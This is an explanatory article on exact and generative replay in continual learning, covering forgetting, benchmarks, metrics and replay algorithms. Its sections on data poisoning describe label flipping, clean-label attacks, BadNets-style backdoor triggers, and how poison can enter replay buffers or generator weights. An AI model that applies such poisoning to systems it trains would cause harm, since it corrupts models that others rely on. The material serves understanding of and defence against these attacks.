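# Exact Replay and Generative Replay: Forgetting, Cost, Privacy and Exposure to Data Poisoning

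## Catastrophic forgetting, replay, and data poisoning

Replay is a method for continual learning, in which a neural network learns a sequence of tasks with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. To keep the network from forgetting those tasks, replay trains it on samples that represent the old data while it learns from the new data. Exact replay uses stored original samples, while generative replay uses artificial samples from a generative model trained on the old data. Both leave a trace of past data in the training system, which may reveal that data to outsiders or carry an attacker's changes into later training.

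### Why training on a new task overwrites the old one

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compares the network's outputs with the correct labels, combines the errors into a number called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss.

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits has one output per digit. It is trained first on only 0s and 1s, which it learns to tell apart, and then on only 2s and 3s. The loss now measures errors only on 2s and 3s, so a weight change that ruins the recognition of 1s isn't penalized. Since none of the new images is labeled 0 or 1, training also pushes those two outputs down for every image. Before long, the classifier mistakes old 1s for 2s or 3s.

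This sharp loss of accuracy on earlier tasks is catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 instead showed that simple networks forgot drastically after even a little training on new data.

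The same network can learn both tasks if their samples are mixed together, so lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add that many settings of the weights solve a task equally well, so a large network probably has a solution to the new task close to its solution to the old one. Plain training does not steer the weights toward that solution. The obvious remedy is to retrain on all the data, old and new. Companies often do this from scratch despite the computation it takes, but it is only possible if they still have the old data.

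In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) trained a network on five pairs of digits in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, and then tested it on all ten digits. It scored 19.89%, while the same network trained on all ten digits at once scored 98.17%. Since the ten digits are about equally common, a classifier that recognises only the last pair would score about 20%.

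### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

How badly a network forgets depends on what it must answer at test time. In task-incremental learning the model knows which task each input comes from and only has to choose among that task's classes. In domain-incremental learning it does not know the task, but every task has the same set of possible answers, and only the kind of input changes. In class-incremental learning new classes keep arriving, and the model must tell all of them apart without being told the task. The digit pairs can serve for all three, as the figures from van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias show (final accuracy, averaged over the five tasks):

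| Setting | Question at test time | What the model maps to what | No protection | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This is a 0 or a 1: which? | image and task → class within the task | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this digit even or odd? | image → class within the task | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | image → task and class | 19.89% | 98.17% |

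Task-incremental learning is the easiest because a separate small network for each task would avoid forgetting altogether. Class-incremental learning is the hardest because the model must distinguish between classes that never appear together in training. For example, a classifier could learn to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3, retain both abilities perfectly, and still be unable to tell 1 from 2.

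Readers can't tell from a benchmark's name which setting a study used. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), an earlier paper by van de Ven and Tolias, points out that researchers can run any sequence of tasks in any of the three settings.

### The benchmarks

Research on replay and on attacks against it repeatedly uses five image benchmarks. The MNIST benchmarks use 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR benchmarks use 32×32-pixel colour images of objects.

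- Split MNIST: the ten digits, divided into five tasks of two digits each.
- Rotation MNIST: all ten digits in every task, turned by an angle that is fixed for the task.
- Permuted MNIST: all ten digits in every task, with the pixels shuffled in an order that is fixed for the task.
- Split CIFAR-10: ten classes of objects, divided into five tasks of two classes each.
- Split CIFAR-100: a hundred classes of objects, divided for example into ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five.

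These benchmarks are small by current standards but still in use. *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025), for example, tests on rotated and permuted MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10. Percentages from different papers are rarely directly comparable because the setups vary a good deal. For Rotation MNIST, *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) runs 20 tasks with angles up to 180 degrees, while *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) runs five tasks with angles up to 60 degrees. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias start Split CIFAR-100 with image-processing layers already trained on CIFAR-10, an advantage that other studies may not give.

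### Measuring what a network has kept

The two usual measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task, they test the model on every task and write the results in a grid, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

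Backward transfer compares the accuracy on each earlier task at the end with the accuracy on that task just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

A negative value means forgetting. Suppose a model learns three tasks with these made-up accuracies:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.98 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 0.70 | 0.96 | – |
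| After task 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Final average accuracy is (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.94) / 3, or about 0.75. Backward transfer is ((0.50 − 0.98) + (0.80 − 0.96)) / 2 = −0.32, which means accuracy on the two earlier tasks fell by an average of 32 percentage points.

Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough alone. A model that learns task 1 and then stops changing has a backward transfer of zero, even though it learns none of the later tasks. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments on rotated digits, an unprotected network that trained on each task's data once ended with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes over each task, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40, so longer training on each task made the forgetting worse. Average accuracy can also hide an attack, since it falls by only about a fifth if an attacker destroys performance on one task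 out of five and leaves the others intact.

### Replay, and methods that do without it

Replay changes what the loss measures. In the form used by Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, the loss is a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = r\,L_{\text{current}}(\theta) + (1-r)\,L_{\text{memory}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $L_{\text{current}}$ is the loss on the new task's data, $L_{\text{memory}}$ is the loss on remembered data, and $r$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new task gets relative to the old ones. Umer and Polikar set $r$ to one over the number of tasks. When the digit classifier trains on 2s and 3s with replay, it also sees 0s and 1s, so a weight change that ruins its recognition of 1s raises the loss. The classifier can also compare 1s with 2s in the same round of training, which class-incremental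 learning otherwise doesn't allow.

Exact and generative replay share this formula but get the remembered data from different sources. Exact replay draws on a buffer of original samples, usually stored with their original labels. The buffer is normally much smaller than the full dataset, so some rule has to decide which samples to store. Generative replay draws its samples from a generator, a second model that has to learn each task alongside the classifier. In Shin and colleagues' version, the generator produces only inputs and the previous copy of the classifier labels them, so the old classifier's mistakes can pass into the new one. Shin and colleagues also used the term "exact replay", but only for replaying real past inputs with labels from the old classifier, as a stand-in for a perfect generator. In its wider sense, the term covers any replay of stored originals, which most papers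 call experience replay or rehearsal.

Many attack studies compare replay with regularisation methods, which keep no old samples and instead discourage the weights from moving. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, from Kirkpatrick and colleagues:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

For each weight $i$, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how much the network's output depends on it. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights with a larger $F_i$. Its overall strength is set by $\lambda$. The method is still standard, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes it in its mathematical background.

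On Split MNIST, the method works very well when the model knows the task (99.06% accuracy in tests by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias) but hardly at all in class-incremental learning (20.64%, against 19.89% with no protection). Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), gives a theoretical proof that regularisation cannot teach a model to separate data from different tasks. The method's results also depend on how researchers compute $F_i$, which papers seldom describe. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) got 84.91% on task-incremental Split CIFAR-10 with an exact calculation and 83.38% with the shortcut used in popular software libraries. That gap is small compared with the improvement over an unprotected network (69.53%), but it could matter when an attack study reports a narrow difference between methods.

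### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies the attacks by what the attacker changes.

Label flipping changes only the labels, for instance by marking images of 1s as 0s. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that damaging a whole model this way may require poisoning a large share of the samples. The damage then shows up in ordinary accuracy tests.

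Clean-label poisoning changes the inputs but leaves the labels correct. It suits an attacker who can submit data but cannot control how it is labelled. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can send files to a threat intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Most backdoor attacks change both inputs and labels. Clean-label attacks leave the labels unchanged but typically need more poisoned samples. In BadNets, which NIST describes as the first backdoor attack, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images in 2017 and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. A trigger can be static (the same on every input) or input-dependent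 (different for each). A backdoored model still classifies clean images well, so its normal accuracy reveals little about the backdoor. Researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

Definitions of "data poisoning" also vary. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) use the term only for attacks that lower a model's overall performance and treat backdoors as a separate category, whereas NIST counts both as poisoning.

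### Three points of attack

Catastrophic forgetting can erase the effects of poisoning as well as useful knowledge. Guo and colleagues planted three known kinds of backdoor in the first task of Split CIFAR-10, and all three stopped working after two or three further tasks. Their classifier used a regularisation method without replay. Replay is meant to prevent forgetting, so it may also preserve a backdoor, depending partly on where the attacker introduces the poison.

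An attacker's earliest opportunity is to poison a task's training data while the classifier is learning that task. Some of the poisoned examples may then enter the buffer, or the generator may learn to imitate them, and later rounds of replay will repeat them. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias kept 100 images per digit out of roughly 6,000. If 1% of each digit's images were poisoned and the buffer picked its samples at random, it would hold only about one poisoned image per digit. A generator stores no individual images, so the attack's persistence depends on whether the generator reproduces the trigger clearly enough for the classifier to learn from it again.

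An attacker can also try to damage what the model learned from an old task by poisoning only the data of later tasks. Umer and Polikar targeted the first task by poisoning 1% of the training data in every later task. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022) poisons only the last task's data. Replay helps against this kind of attack because the model keeps training on clean samples of the old task, which counteract the poison. Umer and Polikar call this a built-in defence, but only against an attacker who does not know that the system uses replay.

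The remaining target is the replay memory itself, and attacking it requires access to stored files rather than incoming data. Someone who can write to a buffer can swap an image or a label directly. A generator has no individual records to edit, so the attacker has to alter or replace its weights. NIST lists control over models and source code among the capabilities used in poisoning attacks, and Guo and colleagues identify public repositories as a route for poisoned weights and code. One such repository, Hugging Face, reported more than 600 million model downloads in August 2023. Guo and colleagues' own attacks target the classifier's training rather than a replay memory, but a team that downloads a ready-made generator takes on the same risk.

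## How exact replay works

Exact replay extends ordinary training by adding some samples from the buffer to each classifier update and continually choosing which new samples to store. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a systematic review of methods that learn from a continuous stream of data, lists experience replay and related techniques among the most widely adopted.

### One training step

Networks train on small batches of samples. For each batch, the training program adjusts the weights according to the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that show how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. With replay, in the version that Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, tested, one step goes as follows:

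1. Draw a batch of new samples from the current task (ten in their experiments).
2. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the buffer.
3. Put the two batches together and compute the loss on all the samples.
4. Update the classifier's weights once.
5. Decide for each new sample whether to store it and, if the buffer is full, which stored sample it replaces.

The learner draws from the buffer before writing to it, so a new sample cannot be replayed in the same step that it arrives. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses the same order for chunks of text.

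The two batches are the same size, so old and new data each contribute half of the loss, which corresponds to $r = 1/2$ in the replay formula above. Other implementations give old data much less weight. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) adds the buffer to the current task's dataset and draws every batch from the combined pool. With 500 stored images and 10,000 new ones, less than 5% of an average batch comes from the buffer. Two studies can therefore use the same buffer but replay very different amounts of old data.

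With equal batches, the classifier also sees the stored images many times. In Chaudhry and colleagues' version of Split CIFAR-100, each task has 2,500 images, and the classifier goes through them once in 250 steps. Those steps also draw 2,500 images from the buffer, so with an 85-image buffer, the classifier sees each stored image about 29 times per task.

### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling, an algorithm that Jeffrey Vitter published in 1985, keeps a random selection of all the data so far in a buffer with $k$ places, even when nobody knows how much data will arrive. Storing the first $k$ samples would leave out all later tasks, and storing the latest $k$ would lose the early ones.

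The first $k$ samples go into the buffer. For each later sample, number $n$, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number drawn is $k$ or less, the new sample replaces the one at that position in the buffer. Otherwise the program discards the new sample.

After $n$ samples, each of them has probability $k/n$ of being in the buffer. This is true at $n = k$, when the buffer holds everything. Now suppose it is true after $n-1$ samples, so that each has probability $k/(n-1)$ of being there. Sample $n$ enters with probability $k/n$, because $k$ of the $n$ possible numbers let it in. An older sample in the buffer loses its place only if the program draws the number of that exact place, which has probability $1/n$. Its chance of being in the buffer after this step is therefore

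$$\frac{k}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{k}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{k}{n}$$

Old and new samples have the same chance, so the result holds for every later $n$ too.

With 500 places and 50,000 samples, the probability is 500/50,000, or 1%. The last sample has a 1% chance of getting in. The first one gets in for certain but then has to survive 49,500 later arrivals:

$$\frac{500}{501}\cdot\frac{501}{502}\cdots\frac{49{,}999}{50{,}000} = \frac{500}{50{,}000} = 1\%$$

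Split CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, divided into five tasks of 10,000. If the classifier goes through them once, images from the first task fill all 500 places in the buffer when that task ends. After the second task, each of the first two tasks has about 250 places, and after the fifth, each task has about 100.

### Class-balanced buffers and representative samples

Reservoir sampling gives every sample the same chance of being kept, but it does not guarantee that every class keeps a sample. Chaudhry and colleagues tested a buffer that held 85 images on 85 classes of equal size. A random choice of 85 images has about a 37% chance of leaving out any given class. In their experiments, reservoir sampling often removed some earlier classes entirely, which made forgetting worse.

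A class-balanced buffer reserves the same number of slots for each class. In Chaudhry and colleagues' simplest version, called the ring buffer, each new sample replaces the oldest one of its class. On Split CIFAR-100, with an average of one stored image per class, final accuracy was 56.2% with the ring buffer and 53.1% with reservoir sampling. With 13 images per class, reservoir sampling did better, at 68.5% against 64.3%. A ring buffer leaves the slots for future classes empty early in training. Its samples from old tasks also never change, so the classifier may overfit to them. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to a balanced buffer once some class has only one sample left.

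A buffer can also be filled with samples that represent their class well. The best-known example is *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016), which divides a fixed number of places equally among the classes seen so far. With 2,000 places, it keeps 200 images per class after ten classes and 20 after a hundred.

iCaRL chooses these images by their features, the numbers that the network computes from an image just before its last layer. To classify a new image, it averages the features of each class's stored images and picks the class with the closest average. The stored images should therefore have nearly the same average as the whole class. iCaRL picks them one at a time, always adding the image that brings the average of the chosen ones closest to the class average.

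Suppose each image has a single feature and a class has four images, with values 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their average is 3, so the image with value 3 comes first. The image with value 2 comes second because adding it gives an average of 2.5, which is closer to 3 than the alternatives. The unusual image with value 6 comes third because adding it gives an average of about 3.7, while adding the 1 would give 2. When new classes arrive and iCaRL has to store fewer images of each old class, it deletes them from the end of this list. The remaining images still represent the class fairly well, and iCaRL can choose them without the training data it has already deleted.

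The careful selection may matter less than the balance. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) replaced it with a random choice within each class and found no significant difference. The paper attributes this to the network's features changing with every new group of classes, so images that matched the class average at first may no longer match it later. Similarly, in Chaudhry and colleagues' results on Split CIFAR-100 with one image per class, the ring buffer came within half a percentage point of two methods that select images by their features.

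### A-GEM: stored samples as a constraint

Plain experience replay trains directly on the stored samples. A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, uses them only to check whether an update would harm old tasks. It computes one gradient, $g$, from the new batch and another, $g_{\text{ref}}$, from a batch of stored samples. If the product $g^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero or positive, a small step that lowers the loss on the new data does not raise the loss on the stored data, and A-GEM uses $g$ as it is. If the product is negative, the two conflict, and A-GEM removes the conflicting part of $g$:

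$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, a network with only two weights might have the gradient $g = (2, -1)$ on the new task and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0, 3)$ on the stored samples. Their dot product is −3, so A-GEM changes $g$ to $(2, 0)$. The first weight still moves as the new task requires, the second does not move, and the loss on the stored samples does not change. Plain replay would average the two gradients to $(1, 1)$, and a small step would lower the loss on both the new task and the stored samples.

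A-GEM is a less computationally demanding version of GEM, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in the paper that introduced backward transfer. GEM sets a separate constraint for each old task and solves an optimisation problem whenever an update violates one. A-GEM sets a single constraint on the average loss across old tasks, so the loss on one task can rise if the losses on others fall enough to compensate.

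Both methods mostly prevent forgetting and do little to reverse it. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* reports that A-GEM with 200 stored images barely did better than a network with no protection against forgetting in class-incremental tests on Split CIFAR-10.

### DER++: storing past outputs

DER++, a method from the same paper, stores each sample together with its label and the classifier's outputs for it at that moment. These outputs are the raw scores for each class, before the network converts them into probabilities. They contain more information than the label. The label of a handwritten 2 says only that it is a 2, while the scores may also show that it looks a little like a 3 and nothing like a 0. The loss has three parts:

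$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\right]$$

Here $x$ is a stored input, $y$ its label and $z$ its stored scores, while $h_\theta(x)$ and $f_\theta(x)$ are the classifier's current scores and probabilities for $x$. The second part penalises differences between the current and stored scores, and the third is the usual loss on the stored labels. These two parts are averaged over separate random batches from the buffer. The method is not very sensitive to $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and setting both to 0.5 works well. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) uses these values for its DER++ baseline.

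A simpler version, DER, leaves out the third part and needs no stored labels. But it relies on scores recorded when each sample entered the buffer, and the classifier may have been only half trained then. Just after a change of task, the scores may also be heavily biased toward the old classes. The labels in DER++ help correct such scores.

Both versions also produced classifiers that were less sensitive to changes in their weights than those trained with plain replay. When the researchers added random noise to the weights after training, the loss rose less. They suggest that the lower sensitivity helps to prevent forgetting, because training on each later task also changes the weights.

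### Stored images, labels and features

A stored image has the same pixels in every replay, however much the classifier has changed. It normally also keeps the label it arrived with, whereas in Shin and colleagues' generative replay the previous classifier labels every replayed sample. Exact replay therefore also preserves any wrong labels or triggers in the stored samples.

Some buffers store the model's own predictions as labels because the true labels are not always available in time. *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* (2026), a paper on monitoring trains, describes both this option and buffers that store features from a hidden layer of the network instead of the raw input. During replay, the program feeds these features into the next layer, so only the later layers learn from them.

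Stored features can become outdated if the earlier layers change after the features are saved. Those layers would then compute different features for the same image, and the later layers would be training on inputs that the earlier layers no longer produce. Rebuffi and colleagues kept whole images for this reason. Freezing the earlier layers avoids the problem but prevents them from learning anything from new tasks.

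Feature storage therefore falls between exact and generative replay. Each record comes from one real sample and can keep its original label, as in exact replay, but its content is like generative replay's in that a model produced it and its quality depends on that model.

### Why a small buffer can work, and where it fails

Training repeatedly on a few images should lead to overfitting, in which a network fits those images perfectly but does badly on others. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato thought this was obvious. In a 2019 paper, Chaudhry and colleagues tested it on two tasks of rotated digits with a buffer of ten images, one per digit. After training on the first task, the classifier scored 85% on that task, but its accuracy there fell to 40% when they then trained it on the ten stored images alone.

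Training on the ten images together with the second task's data worked better than training on the second task alone, whatever the difference in angle. The classifier memorised the ten images, since its loss on them fell almost to zero, but it also had to recognise thousands of new digits, which discouraged solutions that work only for the ten. How much this helps depends on how similar the tasks are. When the rotation was so large that an upside-down 2 could look like a 5, the combined training gave 30% accuracy on the first task, compared with 40% from training on the stored images alone.

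A buffer can also be small relative to the data but still large in absolute terms. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained agents that learn by trial and error on 900 million frames of experience. Buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames worked about equally well. A buffer of 5 million frames led to slightly more forgetting, possibly because the agent overfitted to the stored frames.

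Class-incremental learning is harder with a small buffer because the number of stored images per class shrinks as classes are added. When iCaRL learns the last ten classes of CIFAR-100, it has about 22 stored images for each of the 90 old classes and 500 for each new one. Training on such unbalanced data makes the network's last layer a poor classifier. When Rebuffi and colleagues added two classes at a time and classified images by the network's own outputs, average accuracy was 36.6%. Classifying images by comparing their features with each class's average raised it to 57.0%, although the network was trained in the same way.

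According to *Forget Forgetting* (2025), a large buffer sharply reduces forgetting but makes the network slower to adapt to new tasks. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) gives a small example in which only a few new images arrive at a time. DER++ was unstable with 8 stored images. With 80 it was mostly stable, but old data dominated every update.

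### Training with all past data

Even when the buffer holds all past data, exact replay differs from ordinary training on all tasks at once, because training on the enlarged dataset starts from weights that the earlier tasks have already shaped. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) nevertheless describes the two as equivalent. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, prove that forgetting can occur even with all past data.

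Their proof concerns a simplified network with one hidden layer and a sequence of tasks with two classes each. The network knows which task it faces. Every input has two parts: a signal that indicates the class and random noise that does not. The network can lower its training loss by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in individual samples, but only the signal helps with new samples. Signals from different tasks may overlap, as when wheels help to identify both cars and bicycles. For task $k$, the signal that has accumulated after $m$ tasks, relative to the noise, is

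$$\sum_{p=1}^{m} c_{p,k}\left(\frac{a_p}{s}\right)^3$$

where $a_p$ is the strength of task $p$'s signal, $c_{p,k}$ is its overlap with task $k$'s signal, and $s$ is the typical size of the noise. The cubes come from the particular network they chose. Depending on how this quantity compares with certain thresholds, they prove four outcomes for task $k$:

| Right after training on task $k$ | Later tasks add enough signal | Later tasks add too little signal |
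|---|---|---|
| The network has learned it | It retains the task | It forgets the task |
| The network has failed to learn it | It learns the task after all | It still fails |

Failure here means an error rate close to one half, which is no better than guessing between two classes. The amount of signal that guarantees retention rises with the number of tasks, so the network can forget a task if later ones share few features with it. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend starting with tasks that have a strong signal, since these can help with weaker ones.

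In a simulation with weak and almost unrelated signals, the network learned the first of three tasks and then forgot it despite full replay. It forgot less when the tasks overlapped more. Ding and colleagues also trained a standard image network on real images, first to recognise bicycles and then either motorcycles or orchids. Full replay maintained performance on bicycles either way, although the network did better after learning motorcycles. The evidence that forgetting persists under full replay therefore comes from the theory and the simulation.

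The image test of task order also has a weakness. The network reached about 66% on noisy images of pears after training on clean images of apples, and about 59% after training on noisy images of apples. The second sequence contained no clean images, so the difference may come from the quality of the data rather than the order of the tasks.

Experiments with language models support the more optimistic view. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that learning a new task need not cause forgetting as long as the loss includes past data. It adds that forgetting also depends on the model's capacity, the dataset's size and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

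## How generative replay works

The idea behind generative replay dates from the 1990s, when researchers tried replaying made-up inputs, sometimes random noise, paired with the old network's responses. This worked for very simple patterns, but Shin and colleagues found in 2017 that replaying noise did not reduce forgetting for images. Their method, deep generative replay, trains a generator to imitate the old inputs.

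### The procedure, task by task

For the five pairs of digits, the method works as follows:

1. On task 1, train the generator to imitate images of 0s and 1s, and train the classifier to tell them apart. Both models learn from real data.
2. Before task 2, save a copy of each model and discard the images of 0s and 1s.
3. Draw images from the saved generator. They should look like 0s and 1s.
4. Show each generated image to the saved classifier and use its answer as the label.
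5. Train the classifier on a mixture of real 2s and 3s, with their true labels, and generated 0s and 1s, with the labels from step 4.
6. Train the generator on the same mixture of images, so that it can produce all four digits.
7. For each later task, save new copies and repeat steps 3 to 6.

Step 6 is necessary because the generator is also a neural network and forgets too. If it trained only on 2s and 3s, it would stop producing 0s and 1s, and the classifier would have no replayed examples of those digits to keep it from forgetting them during task 3.

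### How much weight the old tasks get

Shin and colleagues left the mixing ratio $r$ open. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, tied it to the number of tasks so far, $t$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{t}\,L_{\text{current}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)L_{\text{replay}}$$

On the fifth task, the new data has a weight of 1/5, or 0.2, and the replayed data has a weight of 0.8. If the generator produces samples from the four old tasks equally often, each old task also has a weight of 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. The same weighting applies when training the generator.

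A constant ratio of new to replayed data would favor recent tasks. Suppose that new data always made up half of the generator's training data. After five tasks, half of the generator's output would represent task 5, a quarter task 4, and an eighth task 3, while tasks 2 and 1 would each make up a sixteenth. *Trajectory Replay* (Palma, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the same geometric decline for any constant weight.

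The weights apply to the loss, so the number of replayed images doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks. In van de Ven and colleagues' tests on Split MNIST, each update used 128 new images and 128 generated ones throughout. Even with one generated image per update, generative replay beat every method without replay in class-incremental learning.

### Three kinds of generator

Van de Ven and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, in their case 100 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. The encoder actually gives a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The loss has two parts:

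$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{latent}}$$

The first part penalises differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. After training, drawing 100 random numbers from that curve and decoding them produces a new image. Variational autoencoders tend to lose sharp detail. When the code does not determine exactly where an edge lies, the decoder gets the lowest average error by blending the possible positions, which blurs the edge.

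Shin and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It also has two networks, but they train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Training the discriminator raises this quantity and training the generator lowers it, until the discriminator can hardly tell generated images from real ones. GANs usually produce sharper images than variational autoencoders but tend to lose variety. The formula doesn't require the generator to reproduce every training image, so it may produce only a few convincing types of image, a failure known as mode collapse. If it stops producing 1s, replay no longer protects the classifier's ability to recognise them. GANs can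 still work well for replay. Of the several variational autoencoders and GANs Lesort compared in his thesis, a GAN with generative replay worked best.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. For each training image $x_0$, the program picks a random noise level $s$, mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$, and trains the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\epsilon, \qquad L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_s, s)\rVert^2$$

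Here $\alpha_s$ sets how much of the image remains. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Diffusion models produce detailed, varied images, and *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning, attributes the recent revival of generative replay to them. But they are slow. The original method takes 1,000 steps per image, and faster versions with fewer steps give blurrier results. In *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023), Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues needed new images for every update, so they used 10 steps for CIFAR-10 and two for small pictures of clothing.

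Any type of generator is a lossy memory of its training data. It may memorise some images, but it mostly keeps the patterns that many images share. A detail that appears in only a few images hardly affects the training loss, so it can blur or disappear. A buffer, by contrast, drops most images but keeps exact copies of the rest.

For simple tasks, generative replay often works well enough even when the generated images are poor. Van de Ven and colleagues shrank the layers of their digit generator from 400 units to 10, which made its images visibly poor, yet the classifier's accuracy fell only moderately. They suspected that keeping an ability takes less information than learning it. To test this, they reset the classifier before each task so that it had to relearn all the old digits from replay, and found that poor images were no longer enough.

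### Where the labels come from

Because the previous classifier labels the generated images, the classifier trains on the original labels of task 1 only during that task. During task 5, the labels for generated 0s and 1s come from the classifier as it was after task 4, which learned them from labels assigned by the classifier as it was after task 3. Original labels, including wrong ones, therefore affect later tasks only through what the classifier learned from them.

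The previous classifier's answer can be a single class or a probability for each class. Van de Ven and colleagues' improved method uses probabilities, because a poor generator often produces ambiguous images. The method also divides the classifier's raw scores by 2 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Suppose an image gets a score of 4 for the digit 2 and a score of 2 for the digit 3. These scores give probabilities of 88% and 12%. After the division, they give 73% and 27%, so the new classifier learns more about how alike the two digits look.

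A conditional generator produces an image of a requested class, so that class can serve as the image's label. Van de Ven and colleagues made their variational autoencoder conditional by giving each class its own region of the latent space, which lets the system replay every class equally often. They still labelled the images with the old classifier, since the generator may not produce an image of the requested class.

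Generated images sometimes do not match their intended class. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) generated images from text descriptions and filtered out the mismatches. The filter removed 32 of every 500 images made by Qwen-Image, a recent generator, and 75 of every 500 made by the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Generated text can have the same problem. In *Expert Routing with Synthetic Data for Continual Learning* (Byun, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote a passage with a question and its answer. One question asked which institutions private individuals control, and the generated answer was "private individuals".

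### One generator or one per task

A single generator that learns every task stays the same size however many tasks there are. Its weakness is that learning each new task changes the weights that produce samples for earlier tasks.

A separate generator for each task avoids this, because the old ones don't need retraining. Storing a full model for every task would take a lot of space, so *DiffClass* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts with Stable Diffusion, which can already generate a wide range of images from text. For each task it trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the large model's output without changing its original weights. It keeps all the adapters and uses each one to generate images of its own task's classes. *DR.WILSS* (Marx, 2026) also applies LoRA adapters to a diffusion generator, but for a model that labels every pixel of an image.

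When Meng and colleagues train a new adapter in DiffClass, they mix in a small batch of images generated with the earlier adapters to keep the style and quality similar across tasks. A flaw in those images could therefore affect the new adapter, but the earlier adapters do not get worse.

### How errors compound

With a single generator, only the first version learns task 1 from real images. Each later version learns it from the previous version's output, so errors can accumulate.

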